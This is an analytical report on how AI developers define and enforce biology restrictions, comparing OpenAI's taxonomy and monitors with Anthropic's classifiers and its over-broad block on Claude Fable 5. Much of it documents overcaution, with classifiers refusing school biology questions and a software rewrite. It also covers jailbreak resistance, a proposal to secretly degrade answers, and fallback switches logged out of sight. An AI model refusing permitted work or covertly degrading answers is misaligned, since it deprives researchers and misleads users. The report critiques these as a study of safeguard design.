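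Outside reviewers of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they were much less satisfied with how the company had reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on the subjective judgement of a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them had rated the model's help with chemical weapons. One automated test may have underestimated the model because the human participants had, by the reviewers' estimate, two to ten times its resources. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although outside evaluators had examined the model for other dangers.

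The last criticism needs some qualification, because Anthropic did work with outside organisations on several of its biology tests. It lacked an independent check of its overall conclusion. Anthropic also concedes that its experts worked with an earlier version of the model that had its safeguards removed, and it suspects that this version had somewhat worse judgement than the released one. If so, the tests made the released model look further from CB-2 than it was. The reviewers saw only public information, so their agreement can't rule out this kind of error.

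If the determination is wrong, biologists using Fable 5.1 might notice little difference, because Anthropic already applies the wider restrictions. The error would probably matter more for security. For models at CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect its models against theft even by well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model without its safeguards. A biology classifier offers no protection against someone who can run a stolen model without it.

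## Published taxonomies of biological content

Developers who decide that a model needs safeguards have to write down which biology it should not help with, and they keep most of these rules private. OpenAI has published short definitions of its main biological categories, while Anthropic has published a list of forbidden uses and some brief descriptions of what its classifiers block. The two companies restrict different content, and Anthropic's restrictions vary by model.

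### OpenAI's categories

The most detailed definitions appear in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI derived its taxonomy from a threat model, an analysis of who might misuse the system and how. It worked with biosecurity experts to map the stages an attacker would go through with a known respiratory virus, then looked for essential steps where AI would help the attacker a great deal. OpenAI used the taxonomy to train the model, build its monitors and select accounts for human review.

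The card defines three categories and calls them the "most important parts" of the taxonomy, so there are presumably others.

*Biological weaponization* covers help that OpenAI associates with real weapons work and considers unlikely to have any legitimate use. OpenAI's examples are evading the checks on DNA orders and making an attack more effective. OpenAI trains the model to refuse all of these requests, even from vetted users.

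*High-risk dual-use biology* covers any "meaningfully uplifting assistance" that would let someone design, modify, propagate, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI trains the model never to give the general public detailed, actionable help of this kind, but the model can still discuss the subject in general terms.

*Low-risk dual-use biology* covers general scientific explanations and conceptual overviews that would not directly enable someone to run laboratory experiments, do computational research or acquire materials for high-risk work. The model can answer questions in this category.

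The definition of the high-risk category depends on what the help would let someone do, so a request with a good purpose can still fall within it. OpenAI states that the category can include work on vaccines, pharmaceuticals and other therapies, because the same help could also lead to a biological threat, "intentionally or accidentally". Suppose a vaccine team asks for detailed help with growing a weakened virus. This would mean propagating a self-replicating agent, so a monitor that blocks the answer has applied the rule correctly, and the block is not a false positive.

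OpenAI restricts some work that it knows to be useful because it expects an attacker to need the model repeatedly, over weeks or months, and many of the attacker's questions would look like ordinary laboratory troubleshooting. If the model refused only requests that were openly about weapons, most of that help would remain available. This argument is reasonable, but PhD students in virology also do repeated, detailed troubleshooting over several months, so this pattern of questions does not by itself distinguish an attacker from a legitimate researcher.

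The wording is less clear for some cases. The high-risk definition excludes toxins and most drug molecules because they do not replicate, but taken literally it includes baker's yeast and the harmless bacteria that first-year students grow. The phrase "meaningfully uplifting" presumably excludes those organisms, but OpenAI does not define it. Practical help with purifying an ordinary enzyme is harder to classify, since it is too hands-on for the low-risk category and involves nothing that replicates. OpenAI probably considers such work outside the taxonomy, because its monitor decides which category, "if any", an answer belongs to.

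That monitor is the second of two checks. A fast classifier first flags conversations about biology. For those conversations, a reasoning model then assigns the generated answer to a category, which determines whether the user may see it. Since the category depends on the answer, a question about a virus can lead to an overview that the monitor allows or to a protocol that it blocks. OpenAI set both checks to favour catching dangerous content and accepts that they will stop some safe uses.

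### Changes in later OpenAI models

OpenAI changed how its models respond to dual-use questions when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training that focuses on whether the answer is safe, rather than on whether to refuse the question, as earlier training did. The paper's example is a question about igniting fireworks, which might come from someone planning a display or someone building explosives. The new method aims for the most helpful answer that stays within the safety limits. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December for GPT-5.2, calls the overall safety approach "largely the same" as for the two previous models in the series.

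OpenAI was still using the taxonomy a year after first publishing it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a monitor that assigns each answer to a part of the threat taxonomy and blocks high-risk answers. The card also gives examples of the dual-use laboratory help that OpenAI restricts: troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for producing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process.

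The toxin example goes beyond the 2025 definition, which covered only agents that replicate. OpenAI may have widened the category, or it may already have had a separate rule for toxins. The newer wording is narrower in another respect, because OpenAI's description of the model's training refers to dual-use research on "dangerous agents", which would leave out yeast and harmless bacteria.

GPT-6 Astra also has more than one boundary. OpenAI trained it with a stricter setting for high-risk situations, in which the model gives only safe, general answers to a wider set of dual-use questions. The company says it can use such settings for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Eligible life-science organisations can apply for a looser configuration. Three people could therefore ask the same virology question and get three different levels of detail, even though OpenAI would put the most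 detailed answer in the same category for all three.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI again rated its new models High for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI also adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after tests showed that they resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safeguards) less well than before. Such an adjustment can change which requests a model refuses even when the written categories stay the same. In outside tests described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full production safeguards refused a task in the weaponization category.

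### Anthropic's forbidden uses

Anthropic's Usage Policy bans biological weapons under the heading "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons". The ban covers testing, deployment, precursors and delivery mechanisms. Users also may not get around licensing or export controls to obtain or transfer weapons.

The separate ban on work to "adjust or optimize" the properties of biological and chemical agents also covers virulence, persistence in the environment, and resistance to detection or medical countermeasures. Read literally, "adjust" includes making a virus less virulent, which scientists often do to develop a live vaccine. The clause appears under a heading about weapons, which suggests that Anthropic does not intend to ban this work. Elsewhere in the policy, however, Anthropic removes this kind of doubt explicitly. The computer security section ends by stating that it does not prohibit authorised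 security research, and the surveillance section also lists permitted work. The weapons section has no equivalent sentence about vaccines or antivirals, though one would be easy to add and would give attackers no information.

### Forbidding a use and restricting a topic

Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids certain uses, while the blocks on its newest public models restrict topics. Both can apply to the same conversation.

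Whether someone has broken a rule about use depends on what they are working on. If a student and a would-be attacker received the same explanation of how a virus enters a cell, only the attacker would be violating the policy. A user can comply by not working on weapons. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, limit their access or close the account.

A topic restriction applies to the content of the conversation, whatever the project. A student who asks about a restricted topic for a good purpose breaks no rule, but she still won't get an answer. To avoid a block, she has to ask about something else, use another model or obtain verified access.

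Developers need a classifier to block answers and a written policy to cover what users do after the conversation, which a classifier cannot observe. To enforce a ban on weapons work automatically, a developer has to translate it into categories of text that a classifier can detect. These categories can match the ban closely or be much broader, and Anthropic has published examples of each.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page about a model from 2025, describes filters that target "extended, end-to-end" work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that could pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic did not intend them to block general scientific discussion, educational content or commonly available information. If the filters had worked exactly as described, very few biologists would have noticed them.

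In practice, the filters also reacted to subject matter. On the same page, Anthropic advises developers whose applications do not need biological or chemical information to avoid those topics where possible, and warns that some harmless computer data could trigger the filters. A published scope like this one describes what the developer wants to block, but the trained classifier may well block more.

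The classifier for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is far broader and covers a large fraction of dual-use queries in fields such as virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. Anthropic does not currently recommend either model for professional biology research or drug development, and it kept that advice after updating the classifier in August 2026. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, currently Claude Opus 5 for biology, which has its own safeguards and may also block them.

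The list of fields shows where a biologist is likely to meet restrictions, but it does not define what is restricted. Anthropic introduces the list with "such as", so other fields may be affected, and within each field it restricts only the queries it considers dual-use. A question about the history of virology should be allowed, but the published wording does not settle whether a question about how a particular mutation affects a virus would be.

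### A taxonomy of safeguards

The word "taxonomy" also appears in the title of the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 brief on biological misuse, but the brief classifies protective measures and not biological content. The Frontier Model Forum limits it to severe, large-scale misuse, such as the creation and use of a biological weapon. It groups the measures by function:

- limiting what a model knows or can do, for instance by filtering its training data
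- training it to respond safely
- detecting dangerous use and intervening
- controlling who has access
- supporting defences outside the AI company, such as the screening of DNA orders

Most of these measures depend on a content taxonomy that the brief does not supply. A developer must first decide what counts as dangerous before filtering training data, training a model to refuse or building a classifier. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that classifiers might screen for dangerous biological procedures, weaponization information or "concerning dual-use research", but leaves each developer to define these terms.

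The brief warns that automated filters may block many legitimate scientific queries, and that systems looking for suspicious patterns over time may flag benign research. It adds that developers could restrict chatbots from operating specialised biological design tools, but these tools have so many possible uses that it is difficult to define which uses to permit.

Two of the experimental measures in the brief would be especially bad for a researcher whose request was put in the wrong category. One is to train a model on plausible but false information about dangerous procedures. The other is to detect harmful use and then secretly slow the model down or make its answers worse. The Frontier Model Forum notes that both could mislead legitimate researchers. A scientist might spend months on a subtly wrong answer, whereas after a refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere. A developer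 with a broader restricted category therefore has a stronger reason to use blocks that users can see.

### The same request under different rules

The table compares how the published texts treat four broad kinds of request. Where a text does not mention a field, the entry gives the most natural reading.

| Request | OpenAI: 2025 taxonomy | Anthropic: Usage Policy | Anthropic: Sonnet 4.5 filters | Anthropic: Fable 5 and 5.1 blocks |
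|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a patient's lab result | Not mentioned, and outside the restricted categories | Allowed, with human review if the result is used to advise a patient | Not mentioned, and outside the stated target | Not among the fields named |
| Textbook explanation | Low-risk dual use, so the model can answer | Allowed | Explicitly outside the target | Not named, but may touch on a field that is |
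| Drug design | Restricted if it needs detailed help with a self-replicating agent | Allowed, unless it serves a forbidden purpose | Not mentioned, and outside the target unless part of weapons work | Named, with many dual-use queries falling back |
| Virology research | Overviews allowed, detailed practical help restricted | Allowed, but no explicit exception for adjusting virulence to make a vaccine | General discussion outside the target, practical work not mentioned | Named, with many dual-use queries falling back |

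The rules differ least on questions about a patient's lab result, which should mostly get through even on Fable 5. The only special requirement, from Anthropic's Usage Policy, is that a clinic using Claude to interpret patients' test results must have a qualified person review the interpretation before a patient relies on it, and must tell the patient that AI was involved. Anthropic includes this rule because a mistaken diagnosis could harm the patient.

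"Lab result" can also mean the outcome of an experiment, which may change the answer. A virologist who wants to know why her cultures died is asking for troubleshooting, which OpenAI restricts for the general public when the work involves a dangerous virus.

OpenAI's low-risk category covers explanations that would not directly enable someone to do experiments of concern. Textbooks include laboratory manuals, whose step-by-step instructions might not qualify even if they are widely available in university libraries. Anthropic's description of the Sonnet 4.5 filters is more permissive because it exempts commonly available information. OpenAI could reach a similar result by reasoning that help anyone can find in a library adds little uplift, but its published definitions do not include this reasoning.

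The taxonomies differ most on drug design. Most drugs are not self-replicating, so the wording of OpenAI's 2025 taxonomy would barely affect a chemist who wants to improve a blood-pressure drug. Some therapies do use living viruses, such as those engineered to attack tumours, and detailed help with those would fall into the high-risk category. The later restriction on toxin work could also affect a few drug projects. For Fable 5, Anthropic names the blood-pressure chemist's field, and many of her questions may be passed to Opus 5, whereas the filters on Sonnet 4.5 were not aimed at work like hers.

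Both companies restrict a good deal of virology, for similar reasons. OpenAI's wording is somewhat more useful to a virologist, because she can expect an overview from the model and a block on detailed laboratory help. She can learn from Anthropic's wording that she will probably meet blocks, but not which questions will cause them. The wording alone does not show whether Fable blocks more virology than ChatGPT, because that depends on rules and classifier settings that neither company has published in full.

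### What the companies leave undefined

The most important terms are often undefined. OpenAI does not explain how much help is "meaningfully uplifting", or how much detail turns an overview into actionable assistance. Anthropic's "large fraction" could mean half of the dual-use queries in a field or nearly all of them. Both companies rely on the term "dual-use", which could describe almost any laboratory technique.

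Other details are confidential. The safeguards section in each of OpenAI's two detailed system cards is a public summary of an internal report. OpenAI says the full report contains material unsuitable for publication, including "information potentially useful to attackers". For GPT-6 Astra, it also withheld the three attack scenarios used to test its safeguards, because they might be information hazards, meaning knowledge that could cause harm if it spread. OpenAI did share that material with selected outside parties, who gave feedback.

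The reason is convincing for the scenarios and the list of critical steps, because an attacker who knew which steps the experts considered decisive would know where to focus. A precise description of the boundary could also help someone word a request so that it narrowly passes.

The case for secrecy is weaker for ordinary permitted work. The 2024 US research policy listed work that typically fell outside Category 2, such as vaccine testing, without describing anything dangerous. AI developers could publish similarly general examples. The comparison is imperfect because a researcher under that policy had to describe a real project to an institution, while a chatbot user can simply claim to be testing a vaccine. But developers could publish a list of typically permitted work without making the classifier accept every such claim.

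More detailed taxonomies would also make complaints more useful. Anthropic asks Fable users to report legitimate work that keeps getting blocked, and uses reports of incorrect blocks to narrow its safeguards. A toxicologist who loses access to Fable halfway through a project can report it, but she cannot tell whether the classifier misclassified her question or correctly blocked it under a rule she has never seen.

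## How a classifier's threshold sets the boundary

A hazard taxonomy sorts biology into categories, but many requests fall near the edge of one. The classifier blocks any request whose probability score is above the developer's cut-off, so the cut-off determines which of these borderline requests get answered. Suppose a question about how a mutation affects a virus scores 0.3. The user gets an answer if the cut-off is 0.5 but not if it is 0.2, even though the written rules are the same in both cases.

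A lower cut-off catches more restricted content and blocks more legitimate science, and a higher one does the reverse. A developer could avoid both errors only if the classifier scored every restricted request above every permitted one. The published results for biology fall far short of that.

### Choosing the cut-off

One way to choose a threshold is to limit wrongful blocks and catch as much dangerous content as possible within that limit. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* for an Anthropic system with separate classifiers for requests and answers. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the qualifying pair that caught the most attempts to obtain chemical-weapons information. A pair qualified only if it added no more than half a percentage point to refusals in a public collection of longer chatbot conversations, and the limit was 5% for single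 questions from the same collection.

The other way is to fix the recall and accept however many wrong flags result. OpenAI did this for its biology topic filter, choosing a cut-off that gave a recall of at least 0.95. A cap on wrong flags gives legitimate users some protection, but only on average across the conversations the developer tested.

Anthropic's answer classifier updates its score as the model writes and stops the answer if the score ever goes above the cut-off, so a long answer has more chances to be blocked than a short one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that reduces this problem by averaging the score over neighbouring words, so that a single odd term is less likely to end a harmless explanation.

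Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a classifier that separates the two kinds of request better, and written rules about permitted content help. When Sharma and colleagues added training examples generated from a list of harmless topics, the classifiers' ability to stop restricted content improved by over 40%, probably because harmless questions then scored lower, which allowed a lower cut-off within the same cap on wrong blocks.

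In the *BioFirewall* tests, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 83% of toxin sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 76%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But Sonnet 5 also declined 38% of the benign sequences, against 7% for Opus 4.8. Blocking far more harmless biology therefore doesn't necessarily make a system much better at stopping the dangerous kind. These were refusals by the models themselves, with no classifier cut-off involved, but the same is probably true of classifiers.

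### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

In July 2025, OpenAI published accuracy figures for its biology safeguards in the system card for ChatGPT agent. The safeguards cover all of the product's traffic and check the user's messages, the model's calls to external tools and the final answer.

When the first stage, the fast topic filter, flags content, it sends that content to the second stage, the reasoning monitor that sorts answers by threat category. The filter doesn't block anything itself.

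| Check | What it has to separate | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Biology from everything else | Built to represent ordinary traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Restricted biology from other biology | Deliberately hard examples | 0.838 | 0.647 |

About a quarter of what the topic filter flagged wasn't biology. This hardly matters to users, because flagging only leads to a second check. The 4% of biology that the filter missed matters more, since it never reached the monitor.

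On its test set, the monitor missed about 16% of the restricted content, and about 35% of what it flagged was not restricted. The share of dangerous content that the whole system catches can't be estimated by multiplying the two recall figures, which would give 80%. The topic filter's misses were biology of any kind, perhaps passing mentions in conversations about something else, and the monitor was tested on much harder material than it would normally receive.

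OpenAI built the monitor's test from examples that biology experts labelled. Some were cases that an earlier version had missed, and others lay on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The test is good for comparing versions of the monitor and finding weaknesses, but it can't measure how often the monitor blocks an ordinary biologist, because ordinary traffic is different. Ordinary questions are mostly easier, so the monitor should make fewer errors per question. But restricted requests are also much rarer in ordinary traffic, which lowers precision even when the classifier performs well.

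Even on the test itself, the false-positive rate can't be calculated from the two figures alone, because it also depends on what share of the examples were restricted, which OpenAI does not report. The monitor would have wrongly flagged about 46% of the other examples if half were restricted, or about 20% if three in ten were.

The topic filter's figures are a better guide to normal use because its test set imitated real traffic. However, the labels were synthetic and may contain mistakes.

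OpenAI has since added to this design. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two larger models in that family have extra classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can interrupt an unsafe answer as the model generates it. The card also reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on the largest model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, though they can create friction for benign users. For GPT-6 Astra, released that September, OpenAI reports safer handling of harmful requests and fewer needless refusals than for GPT-5.6, but that comparison covers many subjects and tests the model without its surrounding monitors. None of these results measures the biology monitor's recall or precision, so they can't update the 2025 figures.

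### When restricted requests are rare

When restricted requests are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000,000 biology requests belong to the restricted category. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 95 of those 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000 legitimate requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

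The table adds two more cut-offs for the same imaginary classifier. All the numbers are invented.

| Cut-off | Recall | False-positive rate | Restricted requests caught | Restricted requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 20 | About 1,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 95 | 5 | About 10,000 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 99 | 1 | About 50,000 |

Moving from the high cut-off to the middle one catches 15 more restricted requests and blocks about 9,000 more legitimate ones, or 600 for each extra catch. Moving on to the low one catches only four more and blocks another 40,000, or 10,000 for each. Real classifiers have different numbers, but the last few percentage points of recall usually block the most legitimate requests for each extra catch.

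A second stage makes high recall more practical. If the first check sends suspicious requests to a better classifier instead of refusing them, the developer can set the first cut-off very low, and the second check clears most of the mistakes before users notice. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system would have refused about 0.05%, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges.

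### Refusals on ordinary traffic

Anthropic's papers report that an early prototype classifier, with rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because its developers had put robustness ahead of usability. An improved system for the same weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Its developers had recalibrated the cut-offs, but they had also expanded the rules on permitted content and the training data, so the new cut-offs account for only part of the improvement.

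The figure people usually quote from the 2025 paper is lower still, an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points. It comes from another version of the system and a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. The increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers*. That version's rules covered only chemical weapons, so a biologist can learn very little from the figure.

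For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, measured by running the classifiers in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is flattering because the 0.38% came from a different set of rules guarding a different model. In the paper's own comparison, the previous generation of classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the improvement was closer to a third. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they took far more compute to run and were easier to defeat.

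Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused. The difference is probably small, because so few users ask for weapons information. These rates also come from classifiers with a fairly narrow target, so they don't apply to the much broader restrictions on Claude Fable 5.

### Why biologists see a different rate

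A biology classifier can have a low refusal rate over all traffic and still block many biologists, because most people use chatbots for things like emails, code or homework, which it has no reason to block. Suppose one conversation in 500 is with a professional biologist, and a classifier wrongly blocks a fifth of those conversations and nothing else. Its refusal rate over all traffic would be 0.04%, which is lower than the figure Anthropic published.

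Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in chemistry. They ran the same chemical-weapons classifiers on increasingly specialised material.

| Material | Wrong or additional blocks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Chemistry exam questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Users' questions about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA, a test written to be hard to look up | 26.05% |

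The rate on the graduate questions was nearly 70 times the rate on ordinary traffic. The researchers attribute this mainly to the classifiers' limited grasp of advanced science. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while stopping the same share of restricted content. This is encouraging, but a developer that runs a classifier on every conversation has a strong incentive to keep it small.

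Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the protections introduced with Claude Opus 4, describes a test of how quickly the company could retrain a classifier against newly discovered weaknesses. The retraining worked, but the share of GPQA biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the classifier had probably begun blocking general biology more often, and that adding more examples of harmless advanced biology could fix this.

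According to the same report, Anthropic's pre-release classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer for 72.3% of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. The test measures practical knowledge of virology and leaves out some clearly hazardous information. Anthropic presented the result as evidence that its classifiers covered a broad range of harmful biology. A virologist with a similar problem at the bench would see a tool that fails her most of the time. Both readings are fair, because Anthropic has decided to restrict much of this kind of help.

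Exam questions only partly represent what biologists ask chatbots. Biologists also ask for help fixing code and shortening abstracts, so a classifier should block a smaller share of their requests than of hard biology questions. But a project involves many requests. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a researcher who sent 50 would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrong block. In practice, blocks probably cluster by subject, so a toxicologist would see many more of them than an ecologist.

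The design of the first stage can add to the imbalance. OpenAI's topic filter clears people who aren't discussing biology, but it sends the monitor nearly everything a biologist writes, so it gives biologists little protection. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm instead of a topic. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. The second stage can only partly correct this, because the probe's score makes up slightly more than half of the final score.

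### The case for favouring recall

OpenAI explains in a note to its 2025 figures that it favours recall to put safety first. This reflects a judgement about which error does more harm. A wrong block usually wastes some of a scientist's time, whereas a missed request could, in the worst case, contribute to a pandemic.

A developer can use decision theory to turn this judgement into a cut-off. Let *p* be the probability that a request is restricted, *M* the harm from missing a restricted request and *W* the harm from wrongly blocking a legitimate one. Blocking is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*. If a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a wrong block, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being restricted. The lowest cut-off in the invented table is justified only if a miss is at least 10,000 times as harmful as a wrong block.

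Nobody knows the real ratio. Anthropic acknowledges in its safeguards report that it cannot yet confidently quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Almost any cut-off can therefore look reasonable to someone who assumes a large enough disaster. The average missed request would also do much less harm than the disaster itself, since most would come from people who intend no harm or would fail anyway.

The developers' threat models weaken the case for extreme recall a little further. Anthropic expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and OpenAI also assumes persistent use. If each dangerous request had an independent 84% chance of being caught, a long project would almost certainly fail or attract attention. The developers would reply that misses aren't independent, because a weakness that lets one request through may also let the next one through. This is a good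 reason to look for such weaknesses, but it doesn't show that lowering the threshold for everyone is the best remedy.

The whole public benefits if a classifier prevents an attack, but the wrong blocks fall mostly on life scientists, including those who develop vaccines and treatments. Even a refusal rate of 0.05% across all chatbot users may therefore be a heavy burden for this one profession. Favouring recall can still be right, as many safety rules burden one trade for the benefit of others. But that decision should weigh the risk of misuse against the harm to biological research, and a refusal rate averaged over all users doesn't measure either of them.

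Developers can reduce the burden without changing the cut-off for the public. Anthropic already let users with a legitimate need apply for an exemption from the classifiers, according to its 2025 report. OpenAI goes further for approved organisations using its life-science model. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), it does not use an automated monitor to block their answers in real time, and relies on vetting, the model's own refusal of weapons requests and later review. For everyone else, the most useful step would be to publish false-positive rates by field, measured on real questions from working scientists.

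## The biology block on Claude Fable 5 and its revision

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost every question about biology. Eight weeks later, it replaced that classifier with a narrower one and publicly explained how, which makes this the best-documented case of a developer revising a biology category.

The original block affected users for less than six of those eight weeks. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended Fable for everyone until 1 July.

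### Why the block was so broad

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had targeted a small set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because models had become better at real scientific work and it had become concerned that well-resourced attackers might want help with highly risky research. Anthropic had judged in the system card that the model could significantly help such attackers if it had no safeguards.

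The announcement illustrates the second reason with a task from gene therapy, which uses modified viruses to carry treatments into cells. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. It did better than specialised protein models, despite having no specific training for the task. Anthropic called shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict, but warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. A filter that looks for weapons requests would probably let such a question through because it doesn't mention weapons.

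That argument supports restricting research biology, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot should refuse to discuss natural selection. Anthropic attributed those refusals to its wish to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Training a classifier to separate a biology lesson from a research project takes repeated tuning and tests of whether people can get around it. Anthropic later estimated that finishing this work first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for all its users, most of whom had no interest in biology.

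Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covered biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Because it was averaged over all users, the safeguards could have blocked almost every biology session and still stayed under 5%, as long as biology came up in fewer than about one session in 20.

### What a fallback does to a conversation

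At launch, the fallback model in Anthropic's apps was Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

According to Anthropic's help page, once a flagged question switches a conversation to Opus, it stays there until the user changes back. Even then, the question remains in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so a single flagged remark can move a long session on another subject to the weaker model. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation.

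Developers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface don't get a fallback unless they set one up, and without one a flagged request stops. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch from Fable to Opus in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Researchers testing Fable who didn't search the logs could credit it with answers that Opus had written.

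### What users met

Rob Patro maintains a widely used program that estimates gene activity from sequencing data, and he wanted Fable to help rewrite it in another programming language. Patro recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* (2026) that the system immediately flagged his detailed plan on safety grounds and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Earlier Opus models had helped him convert several similar programs. The classifier most likely reacted to the plan's biological vocabulary, although the job was software engineering.

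The block also clashed with Anthropic's publicity. The launch announcement said Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design about ten times faster for the company's scientists, but the public version passed such work to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

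*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small, informal test, provides the only numbers in this episode from outside the company. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Each question went to Fable separately, with an instruction to reply with only a letter. Fable's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%.

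| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about giraffes in an environment that favours the tallest. Another was about how cells use the energy released in the electron transport chain, a standard topic in lessons on mitochondria.

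The write-up has no named author or date, so it is unclear who ran the test or exactly which version of the classifier they tested, though the results fit the launch version. The 36% rate depends on the choice of subjects, and a test with more philosophy would have produced a lower one. Across the four subjects related to biology, chemistry and medicine, the rate was 72%.

There is only weak evidence for the write-up's emphasized finding that school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions. With 15 questions in each subject, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the classifier treated the two subjects alike. The test does clearly show that the classifier did not exempt elementary material. It also wrongly blocked 60% of college chemistry questions, whereas Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifier wrongly blocked 1.5% of MMLU chemistry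 questions.

The testers gave Opus 4.8 the same 120 questions and it answered all of them, so a pupil asking about giraffes would have lost very little in an app with fallback switched on. The loss was greater where Fable's extra ability mattered, which in biology mostly means research. It was also greater in automated work. The testers received an error message instead of a fallback answer, and warned that one such error could halt a larger job.

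### The case against the block

While Fable was suspended in June, an anonymous biologist attacked Anthropic's approach in a guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist complained that the safeguards stopped people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. The exam test supports the complaint, at least for coursework.

The biologist also argues that Anthropic overstates the danger. In the biologist's view, all technology is dual-use, so those who want restrictions should have to show that a particular technology is unusually harmful relative to its benefits. Progress in biology also depends on slow experiments with living things, which reasoning cannot replace, so the biologist expects abilities to grow gradually and give society time to respond to problems as they appear.

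The point about experiments is somewhat persuasive, because attackers need them too, and it is consistent with a small laboratory trial in 2024 that found no uplift. But in June Anthropic was mainly worried about a capable team with its own laboratory, which could run the experiments while the model helped choose them. Waiting for problems to appear is also a poor plan if the first serious one might be a pandemic.

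The post's strongest criticism concerns Anthropic's evidence for the block, which came from tests whose questions and scoring outsiders cannot inspect. The biologist doubts that one of them, a multiple-choice virology exam, measures danger at all. To judge the company's standards, the biologist looked at BioMysteryBench, a set of data-analysis problems that Anthropic shares, and reported finding several apparent errors within an hour. In one, a question about a human organ came with data from mouse genes.

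Mistakes in one benchmark are weak evidence about the quality of another, and the biologist concedes that some of the complaints may be wrong. The post also contains advertising from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, and relies on two of the company's essays. The request for evidence that others can check is still reasonable, and the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 later raised a similar concern.

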